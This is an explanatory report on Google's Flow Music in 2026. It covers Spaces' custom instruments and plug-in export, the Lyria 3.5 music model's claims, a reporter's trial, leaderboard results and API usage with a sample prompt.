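In February, Roman gave two examples of what people could build: a simple keyboard and a "node-based modular audio patching environment". According to MusicRadar's *Google's ProducerAI can create customized instruments and effects in your browser*, the first is a miniature piano that the user plays on a computer keyboard. The second, Node Atlas, imitates a modular synthesizer, an instrument whose player connects separate units with cables. Each unit appears on screen as a box, or node, with one job. An oscillator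 node produces a steady tone, and a filter node removes some of its high frequencies. If the user connects a very slow wave to the filter's control, the tone repeatedly brightens and darkens. Node Atlas also plays samples (short recordings) and has a large set of effects.

MusicRadar also tried Spaces and built two instruments in about ten minutes. One was a granular synthesizer, which cuts sound into fragments a few hundredths of a second long and layers them into a new texture. The other was a basic drum machine in the style of the 1983 Roland TR-909, with a pattern where each step had a certain chance of playing. For example, if four hi-hat steps each have a 50% chance, the machine can play 16 versions of the same bar without anyone programming them individually.

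The magazine's technology editor found Spaces "a little glitchy and unpredictable" but a lot of fun, and more interesting than the service's song generator. Ten minutes is very fast for making two working instruments, especially as the user needs no programming skills. But the review does not describe how the instruments sounded or whether they kept working through a long recording session, which would matter more to a working musician than how quickly the user got a first version.

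On its iPhone app page, Google invites users to build more ambitious things, such as music games and "personalized DAWs". TuneCore also lists a DAW among the things its artists can make. Google's page presents chatting with Producer as an alternative to turning knobs and plotting notes, although many people will use Spaces to make new tools that have knobs.

In May, Google extended the idea to Flow, its video service, with a feature called Tools. Users describe an image editor or a visual effect, and the system builds it. The film-maker László Gaal, for example, made a Tool that gives footage a lo-fi or glitchy look. Everyone on Flow can use existing Tools, but only people who pay for a Google AI plan can create or remix them.

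### What changed in July

On 24 July, Google wrote on X that Spaces "just got a massive upgrade". Music Business Worldwide reported that users could now generate songs inside Spaces and edit them by replacing sections, extending them or making covers. They could also split recordings into stems and create images, lyrics and videos.

All of these functions already existed elsewhere in Flow Music. The remix tools had arrived in April and May, and stem splitting by early June. The update put these functions in the same place as the programs that users build. Lyria 3 Pro generated the songs at first, and Lyria 3.5 reached Flow Music five days later.

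A practice app for a bass player shows why the location matters. Before the update, the player could have asked Spaces for a metronome, a drum machine and a simple synthesizer that plays chords. Practising with a full band would have meant making a song elsewhere in Flow Music, splitting it into stems, downloading them and loading them into the app, if the app could accept them.

After the update, the app could have a button marked "new song" and a few menus for style, key and tempo:

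1. The player chooses a slow blues in E and presses the button. The app sends the request to Lyria, which generates a song.
2. The app has the song split into drums, bass, vocals and everything else, then mutes the bass so that the player can take over the part.
3. When the song becomes too familiar, a second button requests a reggae cover with the same melody and structure. The player has to find a new bass line for music whose form they already know.
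4. The app shows the lyrics on the screen, which helps the player keep their place.

The app would suit a guitarist less well, because Flow Music's four stems do not include one for guitar.

The example assumes that an app can call the new functions itself. Google's phrase "do it all right inside Spaces" suggests this, but it could also mean that the song tools are available alongside the app in the same workspace. In that case the player would still have to generate and split the song by hand before practising with it. That would be more convenient than downloading and uploading files, but much less useful to someone designing an instrument, because no button in the instrument could make new music.

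### Is it an all-in-one studio?

The day after the announcement, Digital Trends published Varun Mirchandani's article *Google Flow Music Spaces is becoming an all-in-one AI music studio* (Mirchandani, 2026). The headline is careful, since "is becoming" allows that parts of the studio may still be missing. The article's summary describes Spaces as "collaborative workspaces", whereas Google calls it a vibe coding tool.

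Google's description fits the features better. People can collaborate by sharing a Space or remixing somebody else's, but they take turns. None of the July additions lets two musicians work on the same song or instrument at the same time. Google Labs has a separate experiment for real-time work, Play with Putty, which Google describes as "collaborative vibe coding" in which teams build tools and websites together. Google also uses the word "studio" more broadly, to mean Flow Music as a whole. Spaces is one part of that studio, and in July it gained access to most of the other parts.

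"All-in-one" is harder to judge because it depends on what a musician expects a studio to contain. Besides recording, arranging and mixing, a DAW lets a musician correct individual notes and change the volume and effects over the course of a song. DAWs also keep gaining features. Kirn tried the public beta of Ableton Live 13, one of the most widely used DAWs, and listed a new step sequencer, a drum synthesizer, an ambient looper and several new effects (*Ableton Live 13 hands-on*, 2026). Kirn was also glad that Ableton had made "no mention of AI".

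Live 13 adds support for ARA 2, a standard that gives a plug-in access to a whole recording at once. An ordinary plug-in receives the sound only as it plays. Melodyne, a pitch-correction program, uses ARA 2 to find the separate notes in a performance. If a singer is slightly flat on one word, the musician can raise that note and keep the rest of the take, including the singer's breath and timing. Flow Music would regenerate the whole passage. According to the unofficial documentation from June, Flow Music could not edit uploaded recordings, so a band that wanted to fix its own vocal would have needed a DAW.

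Unlike Live, Spaces can write the lyrics, generate the whole band, and make cover art and a music video. A person starting with only an idea could plausibly publish a song without opening another program. "All-in-one" is a fair description for that person, but not for a musician who starts with a microphone and a guitar.

In principle, users could ask Spaces to build missing tools such as a multitrack recorder or a mixer, but a DAW is a far larger program than a drum machine. It has to keep dozens of tracks in time with each other, record without a noticeable delay and never lose a take. MusicRadar's two small instruments were somewhat unreliable, so a home-made DAW is more likely to be useful for sketching ideas than to replace Live or Logic.

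### Suno Studio and Udio Sessions

Google's two best-known rivals had built their own editors about a year earlier. In June 2025, Udio released Sessions, which shows a song visually and lets the user move, extend or replace its sections. Suno followed in September 2025 with Suno Studio, a DAW that combines song generation with stem separation and multitrack editing. According to Music Business Worldwide, the July update brought Flow Music closer to both.

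The update brought Flow Music closer to Udio's product than to Suno's. Udio's Sessions is built around replacing and extending sections, and Spaces can now do both. Suno Studio adds a generator to the normal layout of a DAW, with separate tracks that the musician can edit alongside each other. Google's list of new features includes stem splitting but no multitrack editor for the stems, though a user can ask Spaces to build one.

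However, neither Suno Studio nor Sessions, as Music Business Worldwide describes them, lets users invent an instrument, and this is what sets Spaces apart. Someone who wants to finish a song this evening will probably prefer a ready-made editor, but Spaces may better suit someone who wants an unusual instrument, such as a drum machine that skips one beat in eight.

Musicians also need to get their work out of these services. When Udio launched Sessions, its chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, said that artists were "often jumping between platforms" and that the editor would fit into the way they worked. By August 2026, according to RGB.ir, Udio offered no downloads and Suno limited the number per month, while Flow Music allowed them on every plan. Without downloads, Udio's editor was hard to fit into work that spanned several platforms. Flow Music users could export songs and stems that summer,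 but the instruments they built in Spaces stayed in the browser, so a musician who wanted to use one in a DAW had to record its output.

### Plug-ins for other studios

Google closed that gap in early October, when it let users export their Spaces as VST3 and AU plug-ins. Synthtopia's *Google Wants You To Vibe Code Audio Plugins* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which Google said that producers could now build tools for "their familiar production workflows". This weakens the idea that Spaces was meant to contain the entire studio, because two and a half months after the July update, Google was promoting it as a way to build tools for other companies' music software.

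Google had heard the same request before. Magenta, the Google project behind the Infinite Crate plug-in, said the plug-in grew out of conversations with musicians who were curious about music models but wanted them inside the software they already trusted. With a plug-in, they don't have to route sound between programs, and they can assign its controls to the knobs and sliders on their desks, which is particularly important on stage.

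A plug-in has to meet stricter timing requirements than an app in a browser tab. The DAW passes an effect a small block of sound, perhaps 256 samples, and the effect must return the processed block before the next one is due. At 48,000 samples per second, that leaves about 5.3 milliseconds. If the code takes longer, the listener hears a click or a gap. An instrument has the same deadline but turns notes into sound. A simple synthesizer or echo can easily meet the deadline on a modern computer, though inefficient code might miss it when a project has forty tracks playing at once.

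Song generation can't work within that deadline. A plug-in could request a song from Google's servers and play it when it arrives, much as the Infinite Crate does with a continuous stream, but it would depend on a connection and on the service's limits. Magenta warned Infinite Crate users that they would have to reset it after ten minutes of continuous music because of a limit in the Lyria RealTime API. In the passage Synthtopia quoted, Google mentioned instruments and effects but not song generation. The bass player's practice app might therefore lose its "new song" button when it moves into a DAW.

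The two formats cover most popular DAWs. Logic uses Apple's AU format, and Ableton Live accepts both on a Mac and VST3 on Windows. But Pro Tools, which is common in professional recording studios, uses a third format, AAX, so even after the October export its users would need extra software that can load one of the other formats. In April, The Neuron's podcast *This AI just made our podcast theme song*, with guest Kendall Rankin of the Flow Music team, had introduced Spaces as a way to make a plug-in for "Pro Tools or whatever DAW you use".

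Musicians have other ways to make plug-ins with AI. MusicRadar described Amorph, a free program that produces instruments and effects in the VST3 and AU formats. The user writes a request, which Amorph expands into detailed instructions. The user then pastes these into a chatbot and copies the resulting code back into Amorph. Another program, ChatDSP, works through Max for Live, which comes with the most expensive edition of Ableton Live. Spaces users don't have to copy and paste code, and they can alter each other's work.

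Sound On Sound's *Vibe Coding* explains how to build plug-ins with a general chatbot and the DAW Reaper, which can compile the code itself. In its writer's trials, Anthropic's Claude consistently wrote better plug-in code than ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. Gemini runs Flow Music's Producer assistant, so the trials are relevant, but only as indirect evidence. They did not include Spaces, which may give the model instructions and ready-made parts that an ordinary chat lacks, and coding models improve quickly. A direct comparison would involve building the same synthesizer with each tool, loading the results into the same DAW and counting the clicks and crashes.

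There may soon be more home-made plug-ins than anybody can try. Smith, in *APG in the Age of A.I*, called the recent rise in submissions to the review site Audio Plugin Guy "phenomenal" and assumed that AI was the main cause. Synthtopia asked its readers whether the flood of new music software had become "noise" for them. This is less of a problem for Spaces if people use it as Google suggests, to make tools for their own habits. A plug-in then succeeds if it suits its one user, and it doesn't need to be submitted for review. By November, Engadget's *Vibe coding is changing how musicians customize their gear* (Hively, 2026) was treating the practice as a trend among musicians.

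On 19 November, Google showed work by artists from its latest residencies, which it calls Flow Sessions and Flow Music Sessions (unrelated to Udio's editor). *See some of the work from Google Flow and Flow Music Sessions* (Doyle, 2026) presents visual pieces alongside custom audio tools that the artists built with Google's AI. Featuring these tools suggests that Google now regards instrument-building as one of Flow Music's main attractions rather than a minor addition to the song generator. The showcase is a weak test of Spaces because Google ran the residencies and selected the work. MusicRadar's ten-minute trial in February was independent, but it predated the song tools and the plug-in export.

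## 29 and 30 July 2026: Lyria 3.5 is released and a reporter tries it

On Wednesday 29 July, five days after the Spaces update, Google (2026) added Lyria 3.5 to Flow Music. The announcement, which was under 150 words long, included a demonstration song and claimed that the new model produced richer melodies, better lyrics and more expressive vocals, and gave users easier control over tempo and length. Android Authority's *Google’s new Lyria 3.5 model promises richer, more emotional music* (2026) presented these as improvements on the previous model, presumably Lyria 3 Pro, though Google did not say which model it was comparing with.

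### Google's four claims and how to test them

Google promised "richer, more complex melodic structures that sound more natural". A listener would probably hear less repetition within a verse and a stronger link between the verse and the chorus. *YuE2* (2026), a paper on a song generator that anyone can download, illustrates the difference with two songs made from the same prompt and lyrics. In one, the verse repeats the notes B, D, E, E four times. In the other, for which the model wrote a score before generating the sound, the verse varies its opening pattern and the chorus brings the pattern back an octave higher.

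The same researchers tested whether people could hear such differences. Four expert listeners compared pairs of songs made with and without a score, without knowing which was which. For melody, 44% of their 200 judgments favoured the songs made with a score, 29.5% favoured those made without one, and the rest were ties. Google could run the same test on Lyria 3.5 and Lyria 3 Pro. Software can count how many different notes a melody uses, but a more complicated tune isn't always more natural, so the test would need listeners.

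The claim about lyrics covers their quality, "prompt adherence" and "structural awareness". If a user asks for a song about a lost dog, the second verse should still be about the dog. The chorus should repeat the same words, and the song should include a bridge if the user asked for one.

One way to check is to turn each request into yes-or-no questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, did this for 100 requests based on real ones from the music service Mureka. A language model drafted the questions and three music experts corrected them. Another AI model then answered the questions from each song's audio. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with experts' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. A common measure that gives a single score for how well a recording matches a text had a correlation of 0.25. The questions cover musical features such as instruments, mood and structure,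 so a test of Google's claim would need similar questions about the words. Liu and colleagues tested ten commercial models but no version of Lyria.

The third claim is about singing. Google promised "more realistic and emotionally nuanced vocals", which only listeners can judge, and "improved pronunciation", which is easy to measure with software. Speech recognition software transcribes the vocals, and a program compares the transcript with the intended lyrics one phoneme (a single speech sound, such as the "th" in "think") at a time. The error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra phonemes divided by the number in the lyrics.

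*YuE2* reports about 6 errors per 100 phonemes for Suno v5.5 and about 25 for MiniMax Music 2.6 on 192 requests in Chinese and English. These figures count only the more accurate of two songs for each request, so the typical song would have been somewhat worse. The paper did not test Lyria.

The claim that users can control tempo and length is the easiest to check because they ask for each as a number. At 120 beats a minute in 4/4 time, a bar lasts two seconds, so a three-minute song has 90 bars. That is enough for an eight-bar introduction, two verses and three choruses of 16 bars each, and a two-bar ending.

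At most tempos, three minutes is not a whole number of bars. One of Google DeepMind's sample prompts asks for 95 beats a minute, at which three minutes is 285 beats, or 71¼ bars. A song that stopped after exactly three minutes would break off one beat into a bar. The model could reasonably finish that bar, making the song about two seconds too long, or leave it out and stop just short of three minutes.

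Small errors in tempo matter more to someone who wants to add their own parts. If the user asks for 120 beats a minute and the model plays at 121, the song will be a beat ahead of the user's drum machine after one minute. The tempo test in *YuE2* accepted anything within 8% of the target, which for this song would mean about 110 to 130 beats a minute. At the upper limit, the 90 bars would end 13 seconds early. A test for musicians or video editors would need a much smaller margin.

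Lyria 3 Pro already let developers set the tempo, so in July Google was promising easier control rather than a new ability. It did not say how precise the control was. *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*, a later Google guide for developers, says they can "influence" a song's length by stating it in the prompt or giving timestamps for the sections. "Influence" is weaker than "control", which suggests users should still check the length of the finished file.

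### What Google left out

Google published no scores or listening tests with Lyria 3.5 and did not compare the model with Suno or any other rival. It also gave no maximum song length and did not describe the architecture. For the architecture, readers had only the brief description in the Lyria 3 model card.

As Music Business Worldwide pointed out, the announcement did not explain how Google had trained the model or mention the SynthID watermark. It also lacked the language about copyright that had accompanied Lyria 3, and it named no author, although two product managers had signed the February post. Google may still have been watermarking its songs, but users could not tell from the post whether Lyria 3.5 tracks were marked.

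Other developers, including Alibaba's Qwen team, were publishing the technical details that short product announcements often leave out. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), also from July, describes a blind test with 50 professionals with experience making or producing music. They preferred Qwen-Music to Suno v5 in 55.4% of comparisons and to MiniMax Music 2.6 in 66.7%. Qwen's developers ran the test themselves, so it is weaker evidence than an independent test, but readers can see who listened, what they compared and how large the advantage was.

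Automated scores alone would not have settled Google's claims, because such scores can conflict with each other and with listeners' judgments. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own model with four commercial ones. Of the five, Mureka V9 scored best for mixing on one automated test and worst for production quality on another. *YuE2* reports that one automated test rated the best of eight attempts by its model above Suno v6, but expert listeners preferred Suno v6 by 59.3% to 31.6%.

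Developers can make this problem worse by using an automated judge during training, since the model may learn to make songs that score well with the judge rather than songs people like. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) therefore recommends that developers in that case never report the judge's score without a human test on the same songs. This could apply to Lyria 3, which was trained with "critic feedback".

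### "The Cartographer's Lung"

Mike Pearl tried the new model for a Gizmodo article, *Help! I Generated a Song With Google’s New Music Model*, published on 30 July. He started with Google's demonstration, an unnamed pop song about spinning around. He found it pleasant but never wanted to hear it again. He called the genre "Taco Bell pop", meaning music that is not quite good enough for the radio but is played in fast-food restaurants.

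He then signed up for Flow Music. Producer, the chat assistant, suggested starting with a beat or an instrumental and asked what he had been listening to recently. He had been listening to Black Midi, an English experimental rock band. Pearl suspected that the service would avoid imitating a particular band for copyright reasons, so he described the music without naming the band. In a long answer partly borrowed from Wikipedia, he mentioned math rock (rock with irregular rhythms), progressive rock, post-punk and avant-jazz. He also described wordy lyrics, often spoken very quickly, that told a disjointed and often disturbing story.

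Pearl thought he was making conversation and expected at most a drum track. Producer treated his whole answer as a prompt and returned a finished song with vocals, which Flow Music named "The Cartographer's Lung". Producer also offered him ways to refine the song, but he never used them.

Pearl gave the song an "F-minus-minus" for its resemblance to Black Midi. He thought it sounded more like the Starlight Mints, an American indie band of the early 2000s, or like somebody making fun of them. In the lyrics, a map tells the traveller to "turn at the third spleen" and a compass needle points down into "the black lard of the soil". He compared these lines to rejects from the Mars Volta, a progressive rock band known for obscure lyrics. The singer also pronounced "cathedral" as "Cathy-drull".

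Pearl called the song very bad but liked it. It reminded him of 2022, when AI products were "wild and unpredictable" and fun to use. Riffusion, which gradually turned typing sounds into jazz, fits his description well.

Pearl wrote that by 2026 people could slip AI music into streaming services because it was "so safe and hard to notice". Some did it to get rich quick, and others hoped to make money by teaching the method. In 2022, AI music was so strange that a machine was obviously involved, and that was part of the fun. Songs that nobody notices are more useful to people filling playlists for money, but they give curious listeners little to enjoy.

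Pearl's review is an awkward measure of progress because he liked his song for being unnatural, while Google was trying to make Lyria's songs more natural. If Google had fully succeeded, he would presumably have received something closer to the demonstration song, which he had said he never wanted to hear again.

### How much one song can show

Pearl described one kind of music and got another, but this does not contradict Google's claim of better prompt adherence, which was about lyrics. The song's lyrics followed his prompt quite well. He had asked for a disjointed and disturbing story, and a map with directions to the third spleen fits that request.

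The cause of the mismatch is also unclear. Pearl called his description "horrible writing", and Black Midi may be hard to recognise from a list of genres. Producer may have lost some details when it wrote the request for Lyria, or Lyria may have followed the request badly. Google had designed Lyria 3 not to mimic existing artists, so a poor likeness of Black Midi is not clearly a fault. A fairer test would use a checklist like those of Liu and colleagues, who replace artists' names with features a listener can hear. For Pearl's prompt, the questions might include whether the rhythm is irregular and whether the singer mostly speaks.

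The unwanted full song is a clearer failure, but the Producer assistant probably caused it. Producer proposed starting with a beat or an instrumental, asked a question and then treated the answer as a request for a full song, a mistake that a better music model would not fix.

The song is weak evidence against Google's claim of improved pronunciation. Lyria 3.5 made an obvious mistake on "cathedral", an ordinary English word, but Google did not promise perfect pronunciation, and Pearl did not try the same lyrics with Lyria 3 Pro. The mistake also shows a weakness in the phoneme test. Judging by Pearl's spelling, the singer got the consonants right and mainly changed the vowels and moved the stress to the first syllable. Speech recognition software might still transcribe the word as "cathedral" and count no error.

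Pearl had one song from one model, and measuring an improvement would take far more. Suppose that Lyria 3 Pro badly mispronounced a word in one song out of ten and Lyria 3.5 did so in one out of twenty. A tester would need about 430 songs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

He also stopped after the first result, without trying the back-and-forth that Roman had promoted as the service's strength. He could have asked for faster vocals or a different singer, and it's unclear whether that would have helped. His article still gives a fair picture of what a newcomer might get by answering a friendly question.

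### Blind listening tests

The best evidence on Lyria 3.5 comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It ranks music models by asking people to listen to two songs and choose the one they prefer. *Music Arena* (2025), a paper proposing a similar system, argues that such rankings are more consistent than separate studies because they test every model with the same procedure and pool of listeners.

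According to Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, both songs in the test come from the same prompt, and the listener does not see which models made them. Each song lasts about three minutes, or as close to that as the model allows. The company adjusts all songs to a similar loudness so that one doesn't win just by being louder. In the ranking for songs with vocals, each model has to write its own lyrics. Anyone can vote on the website, but the current ranking counts only votes from the company's "validated private evaluators". The company does not say how many there are or what musical experience they have. It says it accepts no payment from developers for a listing or a good result.

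The votes produce a score for each model, similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a model with score A should beat a model with score B in this share of comparisons:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives about 64%. Artificial Analysis says only that its scale is "Elo-like", so the percentages in the table's last column are estimates. The scores come from an autumn 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*. The table leaves out five lower-ranked models.

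| Model | Score | 95% interval | Estimated share of votes for Lyria 3.5 against this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1144 | 1126–1162 | 37% |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 1114–1150 | 39% |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 1084–1120 | 43% |
| Mureka V9 | 1063 | 1045–1081 | 48% |
| Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 1033–1069 | – |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 1048 | 1030–1066 | 50% |
| Eleven Music v2.5 | 1016 | 998–1034 | 55% |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | 1000 | Fixed reference | 57% |

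Lyria 3.5 ranked fifth, though given the uncertainty in the scores, its true position could have been anywhere from fourth to sixth. In November a newcomer, ACE Music v1, took first place with 1160 points, ahead of Suno v6 with 1144, according to DoNews' *反超Suno，“中国黑马”登顶全球AI音乐榜*. If the other scores stayed the same, Lyria 3.5 fell to sixth.

The most surprising result is that Lyria 3.5 scored only three points higher than Lyria 3 Pro. That gap is far too small to rule out chance, and if it is real, evaluators would choose the new model about 504 times in 1,000. Google had promised "significant advancements" in lyrics and vocal quality, but its changes had little effect on which songs people preferred in this ranking, which covers songs whose lyrics the model writes and sings.

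The test could have missed some improvements. Evaluators can vote after hearing only ten seconds of each song, which is too short to tell whether the chorus returns or the lyrics stay on the subject. They choose a favourite without scoring pronunciation separately. The company also asks every model for songs of about the same length, so the test does not measure how well Lyria 3.5 follows requests for different lengths.

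The test may also be better evidence about the model than about Flow Music. Artificial Analysis says that developers typically offer the music models it tests through an API, and Lyria 3.5 became available that way in September, according to Google's *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026). If Artificial Analysis used the API, Producer had no part in the songs. A single track per prompt also does not show what a user could achieve through conversation and editing.

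Suno v6 had the advantage of being newer, as Shulman (2026) announced it in *Introducing v6* on 9 September, six weeks after Lyria 3.5. But Lyria 3.5 also trailed the older Suno v5.5, with 1085 points to its 1171, in Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*. That earlier ranking of music without vocals used public votes and did not yet include Suno v6. Qwen's July report already included Suno v5.5 in its comparisons, so Google was behind a competitor that musicians could use at the time.

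Lyria 3.5 came seventh in the instrumental ranking, one place below Lyria 3 Pro, which had 1102 points. On the usual scale, the gap between their scores means listeners would prefer the older model about 52% of the time. The 95% intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that Lyria 3.5 was worse at instrumental music, but it doesn't support the claim that it was better. Scores can't be compared across the two rankings because they have different voters and reference models.

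The instrumental ranking also includes FUZZ-2.0, the model ProducerAI used before Google took it over. FUZZ-2.0 had 998 points, 104 fewer than Lyria 3 Pro, so listeners would choose Lyria 3 Pro over it about 65% of the time. For people who made instrumental music with the service, the big improvement in sound therefore seems to have come when Google replaced FUZZ-2.0 with the Lyria 3 models, before July.

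## September to November 2026: Lyria 3.5 in Gemini, the API and DeepMind's model page

For its first five weeks, Lyria 3.5 was available only in Flow Music. On 4 September 2026, Google added it to the Gemini app worldwide and announced that outside developers could use it through the Gemini API. PPC Land (2026), a news site about digital marketing, put Gemini's audience at 950 million people a month in the second quarter of 2026. Google suggested modest uses for the model, such as making a backing track for a video, a jingle, a ringtone or a birthday song.

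### Songs in the Gemini app

Users of the app can now select or describe a genre, ask for singing or an instrumental, choose a short track or a longer one of up to three minutes, and start from a template. To use a template, they pick a track from a gallery and change the details, and Gemini generates a new track.

Gemini users can choose between vocals and an instrumental before the model starts, so someone who wants music to talk over can rule out singing. This avoids the confusion Pearl had in July, when he answered Producer's question expecting at most a drum track and got a singer.

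Users still have to describe the music they want. Google advises them to cover the genre and era, tempo and rhythm, instruments, type of voice and subject of the lyrics. Its example is a relaxed indie folk song about walking a dog on a cloudy day, with soft piano and a breathy female singer. Adults can use the music generator wherever the Gemini app is available.

McNeal (2026), in *Gemini hands Lyria 3.5 the mic*, listed the choice of song length first among the new features. In March, only subscribers could make songs longer than 30 seconds. On 9 April, Google announced in *Expanding access to longer musical tracks in the Gemini app* (2026) that more users would be able to make longer songs, a feature it had first given to some business and education customers. The September announcement offered Lyria 3.5 to "all users", apparently including those on the free plan. However, Google's page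 for the music generator says "limits apply" without specifying them, so free users may get fewer or shorter songs.

Anyone who publishes these tracks in Europe, such as an advertiser using a jingle downloaded from Gemini, may also have to label them visibly. According to PPC Land, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August, requires the makers of AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Google's SynthID watermark does this. For some kinds of content, the business publishing it must also tell the audience, which an inaudible watermark cannot do.

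The Next Web's *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user* reported that about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks reach Deezer each day and account for only 1% to 3% of listening. Most of the uses that Google suggested, such as ringtones and birthday songs, would not add to that number because people don't need to upload them to a streaming service.

### What developers send and get back

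Developers can send Lyria 3.5 a written prompt and up to ten images. One sample in Google's developer guide pairs a photo of a desert sunset with a request for ambient music that matches its mood and colours. Google limits the prompt to 131,072 tokens, which are short pieces of text. That is far more than the few hundred tokens in a typical song's lyrics.

The model returns 44.1 kHz stereo sound, along with text containing the lyrics or a description of the song's structure. The sample rate probably did not change from the previous models. Google (2026) gave 48 kHz for the Lyria 3 models in its March release notes, but *Generate music with Lyria 3*, the earlier version of its developer guide, gave 44.1 kHz.

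The usual file format is MP3, which discards some of the sound to save space. Google writes in the guide that developers can also request WAV, a better choice for anyone who plans to edit the music. But the sample code for this option specifies only "audio", not WAV, and Google's model page lists only MP3, so developers who need WAV may want to check which format arrives. At 16 bits per sample, the standard for CDs, three minutes of stereo WAV would take up about 32 MB. The API sends sound encoded as text, which adds a third, for a total of about 42 MB.

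Lyria 3.5 costs developers $0.08 per song, with no free allowance, according to Tech Dev Notes, a site that logs changes to Google's developer documentation. A hundred attempts would cost $8, about the monthly price of Flow Music's Starter plan, which Google estimates covers 600 songs. The API is therefore about six times as expensive per song, but it lets a company put the model into its own product. PPC Land gives the example of Typeface, whose advertising software began using Lyria in July, before Lyria 3.5 reached the API. The software generates soundtracks to match a video's length and tone.

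Google says only that the songs last "a couple of minutes". Developers can influence the length but not set it precisely, so a program that needs exactly 30 or 60 seconds should be able to trim the result.

Lyria 3.5 works out the order of the intro, verses, chorus and other sections before it generates any sound. PPC Land adds that the system rewrites the prompt internally without showing developers the new version or its reasoning. This supports the idea that a language model plans the song before latent diffusion produces the audio, though Google has not said which model does the planning. Hiding the rewritten prompt also makes mistakes harder to trace. If a developer asks for a banjo and hears none, the rewritten prompt may have left it out, or the music model may have ignored it.

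Filters check every prompt and block requests for a specific artist's voice or copyrighted lyrics. When the model writes the lyrics, it uses the language of the prompt, so a request for a French song should be in French.

The same prompt can give different music each time. Lyria 2 let developers fix its random choices with a seed, but Google's guide to Lyria 3.5 describes no such setting, so a developer who likes a song should save the file.

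### A sample prompt, part by part

Google's guide shows timestamps and section tags in separate examples. The prompt below, for a ferry company's video, combines them:

```
A gentle folk waltz in D major at 90 BPM, with accordion,
acoustic guitar, double bass and a low, warm male voice.
Length: 1 minute 20 seconds.
```

[0:00 - 0:08] Intro: accordion alone.
[0:08 - 0:40] Verse: guitar, bass and voice enter.
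[0:40 - 1:12] Chorus: a second voice joins in harmony.
[1:12 - 1:20] Outro: accordion alone, ending on a held chord.

Lyrics:

[Verse]
The morning ferry leaves the quay
With seven bikes, a dog and me.
The tea is cold, the sky is grey,
I'd take this boat on any day.

[Chorus]
Carry me over, carry me slow,
Past all the islands whose names I know.
Carry me over, carry me home,
Back through the wind and the salt and the foam.
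```

The opening lines of the prompt set the whole song's genre, key, tempo in beats per minute (BPM), instruments, voice and length. Google warns that vague prompts produce generic results. For example, "a folk song about a ferry" would leave nearly all of these choices to the model.

The timestamps specify what should happen and when. A video editor could use them to bring in the second voice just as the ferry comes into view. The timestamps also have to fit the tempo. A waltz has three beats to a bar, so at 90 beats a minute each bar lasts two seconds. The intro and outro are then four bars each, and the verse and chorus are 16 each. At 100 beats a minute, the eight-second intro would end partway through its fifth bar.

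The word "Lyrics" separates the words to sing from the instructions, as Google recommends. Without a clear break, the model might sing an instruction, such as one for the guitar and bass to enter. The tags show which words belong to the verse and which to the chorus. Google also suggests other tags, including "Bridge" and "Outro".

The lyrics also have to fit the time available. Each section has four lines and lasts 32 seconds, which allows eight seconds, or four bars, per line. Each line has four stressed syllables, as in "Carry me over, carry me slow", so the singer can put one at the start of each bar. If the verse had eight lines, the singer would have to rush or run past its timestamp.

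Google suggests trying out ideas with the faster Lyria 3 Clip before paying for a full song. Clip belongs to the previous generation, so it can show whether an accordion suits the song but is a poor guide to how Lyria 3.5 will sing the words. Its clips are also always 30 seconds long, so it could not follow this prompt's timeline.

### Why Flow Music can edit a song and the API cannot

If the ferry company likes the song but wants a quieter accordion at the start, someone using Flow Music could replace just the intro. A developer using the API could change the line about the intro and send the prompt again, but would get a new song, probably with a different melody and singer.

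Google calls generation through the API a "single-turn process" and says users cannot refine a song over several prompts. The API accepts text and images but not audio, so a program cannot send the first version back for changes.

Flow Music keeps both the conversation and the recording, so Producer can refer to the user's earlier requests and the editing tools can work on the saved song. To make a replacement section fit the surrounding music, a model needs access to that music in some form. Flow Music therefore probably uses functions that Google has left out of the public API, though Google has not explained how the two systems differ.

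Developers can imitate part of this. The API returns the lyrics with each song, so a program can put them into the next prompt and keep the words the same. A developer could also add a chatbot that rewrites the prompt after each user comment. This would feel like a conversation with Producer, but every change would still generate a new performance and cost another $0.08.

### A short-lived clip model

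On 3 September, Google published pages for two new models, Lyria 3.5 Clip for 30-second tracks at $0.04 each and Lyria 3.5 Pro at $0.08 per track, as Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026) recorded that evening. Google also described the two Lyria 3 models as the previous generation and named the new ones as their replacements. By the next morning, 16 hours after that entry, it had removed both pages. It replaced Lyria 3.5 Pro with a single model called Lyria 3.5 at the same price, and directed developers who wanted short clips back to Lyria 3 Clip.

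Google has not explained the change. Its Korean page for the withdrawn clip model lists the Pro version's code where the clip model's code should be (Google). This may be a copying error, or both names may have led to the same model. The change also left the developer guide inconsistent. It still refers to "the Pro model", and its Java samples request a model that the guide does not list.

As a result, Google's dedicated clip model does not have the improvements the company claimed in July. A developer who wants a short piece with the newer vocals has to request it from Lyria 3.5 and pay the full price. It is also unclear which model makes the short tracks in the Gemini app, although Google advertises the whole feature as Lyria 3.5.

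Google's pages also give different release statuses for Lyria 3.5. PPC Land reported in September that Google's release notes listed it as a public preview. By mid-October, the notes listed it as "generally available", a label Google also gives to models it considers ready for production. The model page, which Google last updated in September, still lists it as a preview, probably because Google forgot to change the label.

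### DeepMind's Lyria page in November

Google DeepMind's public Lyria page, which already featured Lyria 3.5 in July, still presented that version as the newest model in late November. It described "significant advancements across musicality, lyrics, and vocal quality", almost the same words as in the July announcement. The page listed a maximum length of three minutes, with a 60-second clip as a shorter option. According to the page, all tracks carry the SynthID watermark.

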